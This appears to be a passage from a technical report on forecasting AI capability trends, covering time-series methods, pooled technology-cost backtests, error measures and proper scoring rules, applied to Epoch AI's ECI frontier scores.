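M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, tested forecasts of financial markets. Unlike in the earlier competitions, entrants forecast outcomes that had not yet happened. In each of twelve four-week rounds, they gave probabilities for how the returns of 100 shares and funds would rank. Only about a quarter of the teams did better than a forecast that gave every rank the same probability.

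### Pretrained time-series models

The newest complex methods are large neural networks that developers train on many time series and then apply to new series without further fitting. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and synthetic series.

Such a network may have been trained on the data used to test it. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of the 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained time-series models. Only about 6% of the datasets were missing from every training collection. An overlap of 0.1% could shift the percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Someone backtesting an ordinary trend line can keep the held-out data out of the fit, but a pretrained network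 may have been fitted to that data years before the test began.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations each, and forecasting twelve steps ahead. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods did better overall. TimesFM-3's main strength was that it never failed badly. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for any process and length, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods failed worst on seasonal series too short to show the seasonal pattern, which is not a problem for AI data.

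They also tested TimesFM-3 on real data. On 1,000 of M4's monthly series, it did about as well as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in 2018, and worse than the top four. On 101 economic series with values from after its documented training data, it was statistically indistinguishable from the classical methods. The second test is cleaner because M4's answers have been public for years and may have been in the training data.

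Pretrained networks are still not an obvious choice for AI trends. TimesFM-3 processes a series in blocks of 32 points, and the whole joint ECI frontier has only 18. A forecaster could turn the records into a monthly series of best scores, but most of its values would be repeats. Pretrained networks can also get growth curves wrong. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to between 25 and 48 steps, all three pretrained networks they ran that far predicted a decline in a logistic series that had levelled off.

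### Would damping have helped on AI series?

Some competition series are about as short as AI series. The shortest yearly series in M4 has 13 observations after the six hidden years are removed, as many as there are reasoning models on the ECI frontier. However, observations in M4's yearly series are evenly spaced, and there are 23,000 of these series, so an unusual one hardly affects the average. Most grow slowly. Some fall after rising for years, and methods that discount trends score better on those.

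AI frontier series cannot fall, because a record stands until an AI model beats it. Unless somebody revises the scores, the naive forecast can therefore miss only by being too low. People also tend to chart AI measures that are rising quickly. For both reasons, the naive forecast is much easier to beat here than it was in the competitions. Over the eight ECI origins, drift had 61% less error than the naive forecast, whereas Theta's advantage over single smoothing on M4's yearly series was 11%. A method for forecasting AI trends should therefore have to beat drift, or the similar random walk with drift that researchers use for other technologies.

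In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the Oxford economist Castle (2021) better explains which simple methods work. Castle argues that the winners of past comparisons did well because they adapt quickly, and that their simplicity was incidental. Always predicting the long-run average is also simple, but it fails for as long as the level stays away from that average. The naive forecast misses a sudden jump once and then starts from the new level, though Castle adds that it is hopeless while an epidemic grows exponentially.

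This fits the ECI results well. Drift starts each forecast from the latest record, so it immediately reflected the jump to o1-mini in September 2024. The slower progress before the jump still pulled the expanding line down, so its error from that origin was more than twice as large as drift's.

Damping can be tested on the same eight origins. The simplest version halves the rise that each method predicts from the latest record, much as Theta halves the slope of its line. These are the average misses, in ECI points, about ten months ahead:

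| Method | Full predicted rise | Half the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Drift since GPT-4 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Line, expanding window | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Line, sliding window of five records | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Damping hurt the two methods that use the whole history, because they were already too low at almost every origin. It helped the sliding line, whose slope rose sharply after the jump to o1. From December 2024, the full sliding line was 11.2 points too high and the halved one was 1.8 too high. By the last two origins, however, the halved line missed by about 8 points and the full line by about 3. Damping therefore helped when a few recent points produced a steep slope, but otherwise made the forecasts worse.

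The strength of the damping matters as much as the decision to use it. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, drift with φ = 0.98 a month forecasts 161.1 for June 2026, when the record was 162.5. With φ = 0.9 a month, it forecasts 157.3. Software normally estimates φ from the data, but a dozen points contain little information about it. φ also depends on the time step, so a value taken from yearly competition series would damp the trend much faster if applied monthly.

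A forecaster of training compute would damp the trend in its logarithm. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and φ is 0.9 a year. Five years ahead, the damped forecast includes only 3.7 years of growth and is an eighth of the undamped one. This may be a large improvement if growth is about to slow. We can't tell from the competitions whether growth will slow, because their evidence is about trends in sales, populations and national accounts.

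Benchmark scores are the clearest case for some damping. If a benchmark score is at 85% and has been gaining 20 points a year, a straight-line forecast would pass 100% within a year. A logistic curve already slows down near its ceiling, so a forecaster who uses one should not need to add damping.

The competition result that carries over best is that a simple average of forecasts works well. Averaging the expanding line, the sliding line and drift at each ECI origin gives an average miss of 3.9 points. This is better than any of the three alone, because the sliding line was often too high when the other two were too low. Adding the naive forecast raises the miss to 5.3. Makridakis and colleagues stress in their review that a combination depends on a careful choice of members, and the naive forecast is a poor choice for a series that keeps rising because it can only be too low. However, the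 three-way average beats drift by half a point across eight overlapping tests, so the gain could easily be luck.

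## Pooling backtests across technologies to learn how errors grow

Eight overlapping tests on one series are too few to show how large a method's errors usually are, or how fast they grow with the forecast horizon. Researchers who forecast the cost of technologies have much the same problem, because their series often have only 10 to 40 yearly values, so they run the same backtest on dozens of technologies and pool the errors. Their series are the closest precedent for AI trends because they are also short, noisy and roughly exponential.

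### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. The data for each technology give its inflation-adjusted unit cost over 10 to 39 years. In every law the logarithm of cost follows a straight line, but the laws differ in which factors drive cost.

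| Law | What the log of unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Log of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Log of cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Log of the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of the current year's production and of all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | Time and the log of cumulative production |

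Moore's law here means any steady exponential fall in cost, not just the one in computer chips. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft costs. People often explain it as learning by doing, meaning that manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it.

At each origin, Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to all the earlier data by least squares and used it to forecast every later year. For the laws that depend on production, they used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 0.3 is about a factor of two.

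Across the 37,745 pooled errors, the square root of the error's size rose linearly with the forecast horizon, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and gaining 0.024 to 0.028 a year. At the middle of those ranges, the typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty.

Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short forecast horizons, and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones, which Nagy and colleagues attributed to its extra parameter. The Nordhaus law fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the ranking. The choice of law mattered little, since errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

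Wright and Moore nearly tie because their laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for almost all of these technologies. Sahal proposed this explanation in 1979. If cost falls as e^(−at), as in Moore's law, and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law.

### Why errors grow as τ + τ²/m

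The pattern that Nagy and colleagues found is a description of past errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the growth of errors from an assumption about how costs move. They treat the log of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per step, and K is the standard deviation of the random noise n(t), which has mean zero. Nagy and colleagues assumed in their regression that costs return to the trend line after a bad year. In a random walk, a bad year shifts the whole future path, so the natural forecast starts from the latest value, as the drift forecast does, instead of from the trend line.

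Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m steps, which takes m + 1 observations. The estimate is

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m

and the forecast for τ steps ahead is y(t) + μ̂τ. The actual value will be y(t) + μτ plus the noise from τ future steps. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t + 1) + … + n(t + τ)

The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy steps, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². Past noise causes the error in the drift and future noise causes the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

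variance of error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

With unlimited past data, only the τ term would remain, and the typical error would grow with the square root of the forecast horizon. With a short series, the τ²/m term is larger than the τ term once τ exceeds m, and the typical error then grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m steps. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m), where K̂ is the estimate. If the assumptions hold, the result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This bell curve has heavier tails than the normal distribution because a few steps may vary little by chance, which makes K̂ too small. The average squared error, in units of K̂², is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large as τ + τ²/m. That factor is 2 when m = 5 and undefined when m = 3, because the denominator is zero.

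This division makes pooling possible because the t distribution does not depend on how fast a technology improves, how noisy its progress is or how far ahead the forecast goes. Errors from a twelve-year forecast for beer and a two-year forecast for transistors can therefore go into the same sample.

### Noise that carries over

Farmer and Lafond found signs that a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. They therefore modeled the noise as v(t) + θv(t − 1), so a fraction θ of each year's shock v recurs the next year.

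If the variance of v is σ², a single step has variance K² = (1 + θ²)σ². Over many steps, however, almost every shock counts in full once and then again by the fraction θ, which adds (1 + θ)²σ² per step. For long series and distant targets, the error variance is therefore larger than before by a factor of

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, this is 1.9. The exact formula replaces τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

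The table gives 95% intervals for two short series. They extend the stated number of K̂ on either side of the forecast.

| Steps ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m, m = 6 | τ + τ²/m, m = 12 | Interval, m = 6 | Interval, m = 12 | Interval with θ = 0.63, m = 6 | Interval with θ = 0.63, m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.08 | ±2.8 | ±2.3 | ±2.7 | ±2.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | ±5.5 | ±4.3 | ±6.8 | ±5.4 |
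| 6 | 12 | 9 | ±8.9 | ±6.6 | ±11.5 | ±8.7 |
| 12 | 36 | 24 | ±15.4 | ±10.8 | ±20.3 | ±14.4 |

With six past steps and θ = 0, the interval is 5.6 times as wide twelve steps ahead as one step ahead. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, it would be only 3.5 times as wide. Doubling the data to twelve past steps makes the twelve-step-ahead interval about 30% narrower.

The actual width of these intervals depends on K. For solar panels, K was about 0.15 a year, so the interval for a six-year forecast from six past steps would extend a factor of 3.8 either way. For DRAM memory chips, with K at 0.38, it would extend a factor of about 30. The last two columns are rougher because the t distribution is only approximate when noise carries over and m is small.

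### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond used a sliding window of five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 errors. Many of these errors come from overlapping periods, so ordinary significance tests would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated the whole dataset thousands of times, giving each artificial technology the same series length, drift and noise as a real one, and ran the same backtest on every copy. The spread of the simulated results shows how far the real ones could depart from the theory by chance.

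The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate, but without carried-over noise the formula underestimated the squared errors by a factor of about two. With θ = 0.63, both the growth of the errors and the pooled distribution fell within the range of the simulations.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors. Averaging the estimates of θ from the individual series gave only 0.25, which their test of the pooled distribution rejected. The larger value may be compensating for other effects, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether their equation is correctly specified.

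The sample also leaves out some failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at an early origin could not have known which trends would last, so errors on the technologies that kept improving are likely to understate the errors in extrapolating a newly spotted trend.

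Errors shrank as the window m grew from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if drifts stay constant, so the longest window was best. This may not hold for the ECI, because its drift has changed.

### Experience curves and energy forecasts

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law. They assume that each year's change in log cost is proportional to that year's change in log cumulative production, plus noise. If X stands for the yearly change in log production, the variance of the forecast error becomes

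σ² [τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. When production grows at a constant rate, the second term is τ²/m again. In a backtest on 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though it used the actual future production. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years, so it usually contains little information that the date does not. For solar panels, the two laws gave yearly falls of 0.1209 and 0.1213 in log cost.

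The same reasoning applies to forecasts of AI capability from training compute. While compute grows steadily, a curve fitted to compute and one fitted to dates give almost the same forecasts. The forecasts diverge when compute growth changes, and a forecaster who uses compute then has to predict that change too.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the probabilistic version of Wright's law to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). In backtests on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their short, volatile data series also gave wide intervals. Here too, the backtests used actual later production.

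Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that build large simulations for climate policy. The average projected fall between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far closer than any projection from such simulations or from the International Energy Agency at the time, and unlike the backtests, it was made before the actual costs were known.

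A fall of 15% a year was still faster than the drift of about 10% a year that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules. After ten years, that drift leaves 37% of the original cost, while a 15% annual fall leaves 20%, so the trend missed by a factor of 1.9. With K = 0.15, θ = 0.63 and thirty past steps, their formula gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 2.1, so the miss was unremarkable. The comparison is rough, because the 15% is for whole solar systems and Farmer and Lafond's estimates include data up to 2013.

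Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years and compared them with 2019 costs. Moore's and Wright's laws did better than the experts' forecasts, both in their central estimates and in how often their ranges contained the outcome. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The team cautions, in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that it studied correlated technologies over one particular period. Other researchers' projections have tended to miss in the same direction. Vatankhah Ghadim et al., in *Are we too pessimistic?*, reviewed 40 studies and 150 scenarios (as counted in pv magazine's *The future arrived early*,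 2025) and found that renewable energy costs were falling faster than the studies assumed.

Pooling can also supply a trend for a technology with almost no history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The forecaster then uses the range of learning rates seen in technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

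### Can AI series be pooled?

Nagy and colleagues justify pooling by assuming that each technology is a draw from a common population and follows the same kind of process with its own parameters. To apply this idea to AI, a forecaster can borrow the error formula from other technologies and use it on one AI series, or pool the errors of several AI series.

Borrowing is easy to try on the ECI. The best available scores at three-month intervals from 7 February 2024 to 7 August 2025 were 126.19, 127.61, 130.00, 136.64, 142.67, 147.06 and 150.00. ECI scores already rise in something like a straight line, so they need no logarithm. The six changes average 3.97 points, with a standard deviation of 2.08. For August 2026, four steps ahead, the forecast is 165.9 and the 95% interval is

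±2.571 × 2.08 × √(4 + 16/6) = ±13.8 points

or 152.1 to 179.7. The actual record was 162.5. At 14 points a year, the interval is about two years of progress wide, for a forecast of one year.

With θ = 0.63, the interval runs from 148.3 to 183.4. Its lower end is below GPT-5's score of 150. The formula's lower tail is wrong here because it allows for a fall, as in a random walk, and a record cannot fall.

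Measurement error is a further complication because it could account for much of the apparent volatility. The 90% interval on Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, which implies a standard deviation of at least 1.8 points, close to the 2.08 estimated for the quarterly changes. A score that is too high by chance makes one change too large and the next too small, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that noise in costs carried over from one change to the next in the same direction. Their value of θ may therefore not suit the ECI.

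AI trends are also unusually fast. Training compute growing 5× a year has a drift of 1.61 in natural logs, and a METR time horizon doubling every seven months has one of 1.19. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, had a drift of 0.84. Faster technologies in that sample were noisier, with K rising by about 0.76 for each extra unit of drift. An AI forecaster should therefore at least estimate K from the AI series itself.

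Pooling only AI series would avoid some of these mismatches, but the series share AI models, chips and methods, so their errors are far from independent. Lafond and colleagues removed series that were too similar to others, such as second datasets on solar panels. An equally strict rule would leave very few AI series.

The cost of this overlap is easy to calculate. If n errors are equally noisy and every pair has correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

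n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten series are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.0. Adding more benchmarks soon stops helping.

A tester could give all the artificial series in Farmer and Lafond's simulations some of the same shocks. The results would then vary more from one simulation to the next, so the test would reject fewer theories of how errors grow.

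## Measuring forecast error across scales and for whole distributions

Errors on different AI series need a common scale, like the one Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, before they can be averaged. Forecasts might miss training compute by 10²⁵ operations, the ECI by six points and a benchmark score by eight percentage points, and an average of these three numbers would be meaningless. Raw units can also be a problem within a single series. If compute grows a thousandfold over the test period, the error on the last AI model will usually exceed all the others combined.

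### Errors in the original units

For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the two standard measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ eᵢ²]

The average misses in the earlier tables are mean absolute errors (MAEs). The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight. Over the eight ECI origins, drift has an MAE of 4.4 points and an RMSE of 6.0. The June 2024 origin accounts for 41% of drift's absolute error and 72% of its squared error, so the RMSE mostly measures how far off drift's forecast was once reasoning models arrived.

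The two measures are also minimized by different forecasts. The median of a forecaster's distribution minimizes the expected absolute error, and the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The median and mean can be far apart for an exponential series. If a forecaster's distribution for the natural log of compute is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mean forecast of compute is 65% higher than the median.

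### Percentage and scaled errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each error by the observed value and averages the results. This makes sense for compute, which has a true zero, but not for the ECI, whose zero is arbitrary. A forecast of 167.9 for an AI model that scores 174 is 3.5% too low. If Epoch AI had pinned both of its reference models 100 points lower, the same 6.1-point error would be 8%.

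MAPE also penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of twice the outcome has an error of 100%, while a forecast of half the outcome has an error of 50%. A positive forecast that is too low always has an error below 100%, so choosing methods by MAPE favours those that forecast low. The symmetric version divides by the average of forecast and outcome, which gives 67% in both cases. But it can never exceed 200%, so it penalises large errors far too little for compute forecasts. A forecast ten times too high scores 164%, and one a hundred times too high scores 196%.

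Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, recommended none of the measures that the first and third M competitions had used. They showed that these measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data, such as share returns that are sometimes exactly zero. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the error by the average change between neighbouring observations in the training data:

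MASE = MAE on the hold-out data / {[1/(T − 1)] Σ |y(t) − y(t − 1)|}

The denominator is the naive forecast's average one-step error on the T training observations. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squares:

RMSSE = √{mean squared error on the hold-out data / ([1/(T − 1)] Σ [y(t) − y(t − 1)]²)}

In the made-up index from earlier, the changes between the six training scores are 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.4, and their squares average 6. The line's errors on the two hold-out scores are 3.4 and 5.9, which average 4.65, and their squares average 23.2. Its MASE is therefore 4.65 / 2.4 = 1.9, and its RMSSE is √(23.2 / 6) = 2.0.

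A method with a MASE above 1 can still be more accurate than the naive forecast on the same test data. The naive forecast missed the same two scores by 6 and 11, which gives it a MASE of 3.5. Its errors were larger here than in the training data because one forecast was for two steps ahead and growth had sped up.

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports the MASE because it works with the standard tests of whether two methods are equally accurate, while various other measures do not. But Hewamalage and colleagues warn that most error measures can fail on series that are non-stationary or far from normally distributed. The MASE also has trouble with short frontier series.

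Every change in a frontier series is upward, so the MASE denominator is the last training score minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them. For the five ECI records up to June 2024, it is 3.81 / 4 = 0.95 points. Adding one more record, o1-mini, raises it to 10.45 / 5 = 2.09 points. A ten-point miss would therefore have a MASE of 10.5 with five training records and 4.8 with six.

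The MASE's denominator also reflects past growth, which may differ from growth in the test period. The same miss therefore gives a higher MASE after slow growth than after fast growth. From December 2024, the sliding line fitted to five records missed by 11.2 points, but its MASE was only 3.0 because its training window included the jump to o1. From October 2025, it missed by only 3.3 points, yet its MASE was 2.3.

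This matters when a tester averages over origins or series. For example, the June 2024 origin accounts for 32% of the expanding line's total error in points, but 54% of its total MASE. A comparison between two methods at a single origin is unaffected if they share a training set, because both errors have the same denominator.

The uneven gaps between ECI records are another problem, because the MASE counts each gap as one step. A tester could first convert the records into best scores at equal intervals. Converting the miss into time is often clearer. At 14 points a year, a miss of 6.1 ECI points is about five months of progress. This conversion also assumes a growth rate, but readers can see the rate and substitute their own.

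### Raw, log and logit scales

For compute and time horizons, the usual remedy is to take logs of both forecast and outcome before subtracting. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, made the case for this in epidemics, which also grow exponentially at first. If a series grows at an average rate r for a time t and the forecaster expected r̂, the absolute error in the log is

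t × |r̂ − r|

which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon. On the raw scale, underestimating the growth rate by ε costs less than overestimating it by ε. The ratio of the two errors is e^(−εt). Suppose one forecaster of training compute is 0.3 a year too low and another is 0.3 too high. After two years, the low forecast has only 55% of the other's raw error, although both were equally wrong about growth.

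Bosse and colleagues used a log scale to rescore forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. The ranking of the seven forecasting methods mostly stayed the same for a single target, but changed considerably when scores were averaged over many targets. Raw errors were largest around the peaks, where some methods predicted further rises after cases had begun to fall. Log errors gave more weight to missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales.

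Benchmark scores have a ceiling as well as a floor, so logs aren't enough. The logit, ln[p / (1 − p)], stretches both ends of the range. In this made-up example, it reverses the ranking of two methods:

| | Observed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| Second benchmark | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| Average miss in percentage points | | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average miss in logits | | 0.37 | 0.74 |

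Method B does worse in logits because it predicted four times as many wrong answers on the second benchmark as the AI model gave. In the ECI formula, the logit of the expected score is s(C − D), so dividing a logit error by the steepness s converts it to ECI points. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, s is about 0.21, and B's error of 1.45 logits equals 6.8 points, or almost six months of progress. However, the logit is undefined at 0% and 100%, and it exaggerates errors near the top if the benchmark's real ceiling is below 100%.

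Nobody has a scale on which equal distances are equal gains in capability, so forecast errors can't be measured on one. The distances between AI models on the ECI come partly from the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve in capability. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep almost the same order, but space the AI models differently. Time horizons have natural units, but it is unclear whether to count hours or doublings. Going from a 5-hour horizon to a 12-hour one is a bigger advance in hours than everything before it, but the same number of doublings as going from 5 minutes to 12. Even equal numbers of doublings can differ in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

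The eight ECI origins show how much this can matter. Since ECI scores track the log of METR time horizons, a rough conversion is possible. Growth of 14 points a year and a doubling every seven months together imply one doubling per 8.2 points, and GPT-5, at 150 points, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. These are the average misses of the same forecasts on both scales:

| Method | ECI points | Minutes of time horizon |
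|---|---|---|
| Drift since GPT-4 | 4.4 | 60 |
| Sliding line, half the predicted rise | 5.6 | 82 |
| Expanding line | 6.5 | 72 |
| Sliding line | 6.7 | 118 |
| Naive | 11.4 | 143 |

The halved sliding line has a smaller error than the expanding line in points but a larger one in minutes. Its largest recent misses were in 2026, when scores were highest and each point corresponded to the most minutes. The full sliding line has nearly the same error as the expanding line in points, but its error in minutes is 64% larger because its forecasts were often too high.

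Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If two forecasts for the same date are both too low, the higher one is closer on any scale that preserves order. On any such scale, the expanding line was closer than the halved sliding line at four of the eight origins and farther at three. At the remaining origin, December 2024, the outcome fell between the two forecasts. These data give little reason to prefer either method, and a report that one beat the other would mostly reflect the choice of scale.

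### Scoring intervals and distributions

A forecast that includes uncertainty needs a different kind of score. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Coverage is easy to game, because a forecaster can reach 95% by giving 19 extremely wide intervals and one extremely narrow one.

The interval score also takes the width into account. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a study of pandemic forecasts, gives it as

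IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better, and the last term is zero if y is inside the interval. For a 95% interval, that term adds 40 for each unit by which y falls outside. With this multiplier, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the bounds they actually believe. Raising u by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 2/α times as much whenever the outcome is above u. The added width and the expected reduction in penalty balance when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, the M4 competition used a scaled version of this score.

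The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term in the second version is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the other gives credit for honest spread. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is just the absolute error, so it can compare point forecasts with distributions in the same units.

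The log score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, and it needs a full density, which many forecasters do not publish. Its great advantage is that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same under any smooth, order-preserving change of scale, as Bosse and colleagues point out, so the comparison would be the same in points or minutes.

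All three scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters who believe in a distribution F get the best expected score by reporting F. If no other report does as well, the score is strictly proper. Where lower scores are better, this means

E S(F, Y) ≤ E S(G, Y) for every alternative G, when Y follows F

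The CRPS and the log score are strictly proper under mild conditions. The score for a single interval is proper but not strictly proper, because many distributions share the same two endpoints.

This property is easy to lose by accident. Bosse and colleagues took logs of the CRPS values instead of the data, and found that the score then rewarded overconfidence. In their simulated example, the true spread was 1, but a forecaster would have scored best by reporting a spread of 0.9.

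For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an AI model completes a task, one proper score is the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nguyen and Fithian also used elementary scores, which penalize forecasts on the wrong side of a threshold q. The penalty is q if the forecast is above q and the AI model fails, and 1 − q if the forecast is below q and the model succeeds. Every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores, so a method that does best at every threshold also does best under every proper score. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves came close to doing best at every threshold above 0.4.

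### Two records after the trend line

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported an ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The previous high was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both scores came after the 13 reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's September table, which ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, so they can be used to test a line fitted to those records.

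Counting days from 12 September 2024, the 13 records have a mean day of 358.6 and a mean score of 151.22. The slope is 17,553 / 452,049 = 0.03883 points a day, or 14.2 a year. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on day 788, for which the forecast is

151.22 + 0.03883 × (788 − 358.6) = 167.9

The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.156. Allowing for error in the fitted line, the standard error of a new score is

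1.156 × √(1 + 1/13 + 429.4² / 452,049) = 1.41

With 11 degrees of freedom, the 95% limits of the t distribution are 2.20 standard errors either side of the forecast, at 164.8 and 171.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6.1 points above the forecast, or 4.3 standard errors. Under the forecast distribution, the probability of a score that high was less than one in a thousand.

GPT-6 Astra had been released by September 2026. If we use 15 September as its release date, the forecast is 165.8, and 169 is just outside the 95% interval. The table also shows scores for a second forecast with the same centre and twice the spread. Lower scores are better.

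| AI model and forecast | 95% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, line | 162.8–168.8 | 15.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, double spread | 159.8–171.8 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, line | 164.8–171.0 | 126 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, double spread | 161.7–174.1 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The wider forecast does better on every score for both AI models, but the margins vary greatly. For Claude Fable 5.2, its interval score is ten times better, but its CRPS is only 15% better because the CRPS still counts most of the distance between the central forecast of 167.9 and the actual result of 174. If Claude Fable 5.2 had scored exactly 167.9, doubling the spread would have worsened the log score by 0.7. Instead, it improved the log score by 3.1, enough to offset about four such losses.

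Small changes in the inputs also matter. If GPT-6 Astra's date were after about 21 September, 169 would be inside the line's interval. On 8 November, when 169 was still the record, it was only 1.1 points above the line. The newsletter's scores are whole numbers, so Claude Fable 5.2's true score could be half a point lower or higher, which alone would change the line's interval score by 20. Epoch AI also re-estimates all scores as new results come in, so the 174 may not be on quite the same scale as the scores in the September table.

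Doubling the spread is a choice made after seeing the outcome. Epoch AI's own 90% prediction interval is a fairer comparison, because Epoch AI calculated it from data downloaded on 1 September. It refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the ECI, which adds uncertainty about the scores. For 9 November, its interval runs from about 164.4 to 173.9, compared with 165.4 to 170.4 for a 90% interval from the simple line. Claude Fable 5.2 was above both intervals, but it exceeded the top of Epoch AI's by less than the rounding in its score. The interval score is 11 for Epoch AI's interval and 77 for the simple line's.

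### Calibration with few outcomes

A forecaster is well calibrated if events with a stated probability of 95% happen about 95% of the time. This is hard to test with two outcomes, or even with eight. If 95% intervals are correct and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at most one miss in eight is 94%. If the intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, the chance is still 50%, so a test that allows one miss would pass these badly overconfident intervals half the time.

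The check becomes useful with 30 independent forecasts. Four or more misses would occur 6% of the time if the 95% intervals were correct, and 88% of the time if they covered only 80% of outcomes. However, no AI frontier series can supply 30 independent forecasts a year ahead.

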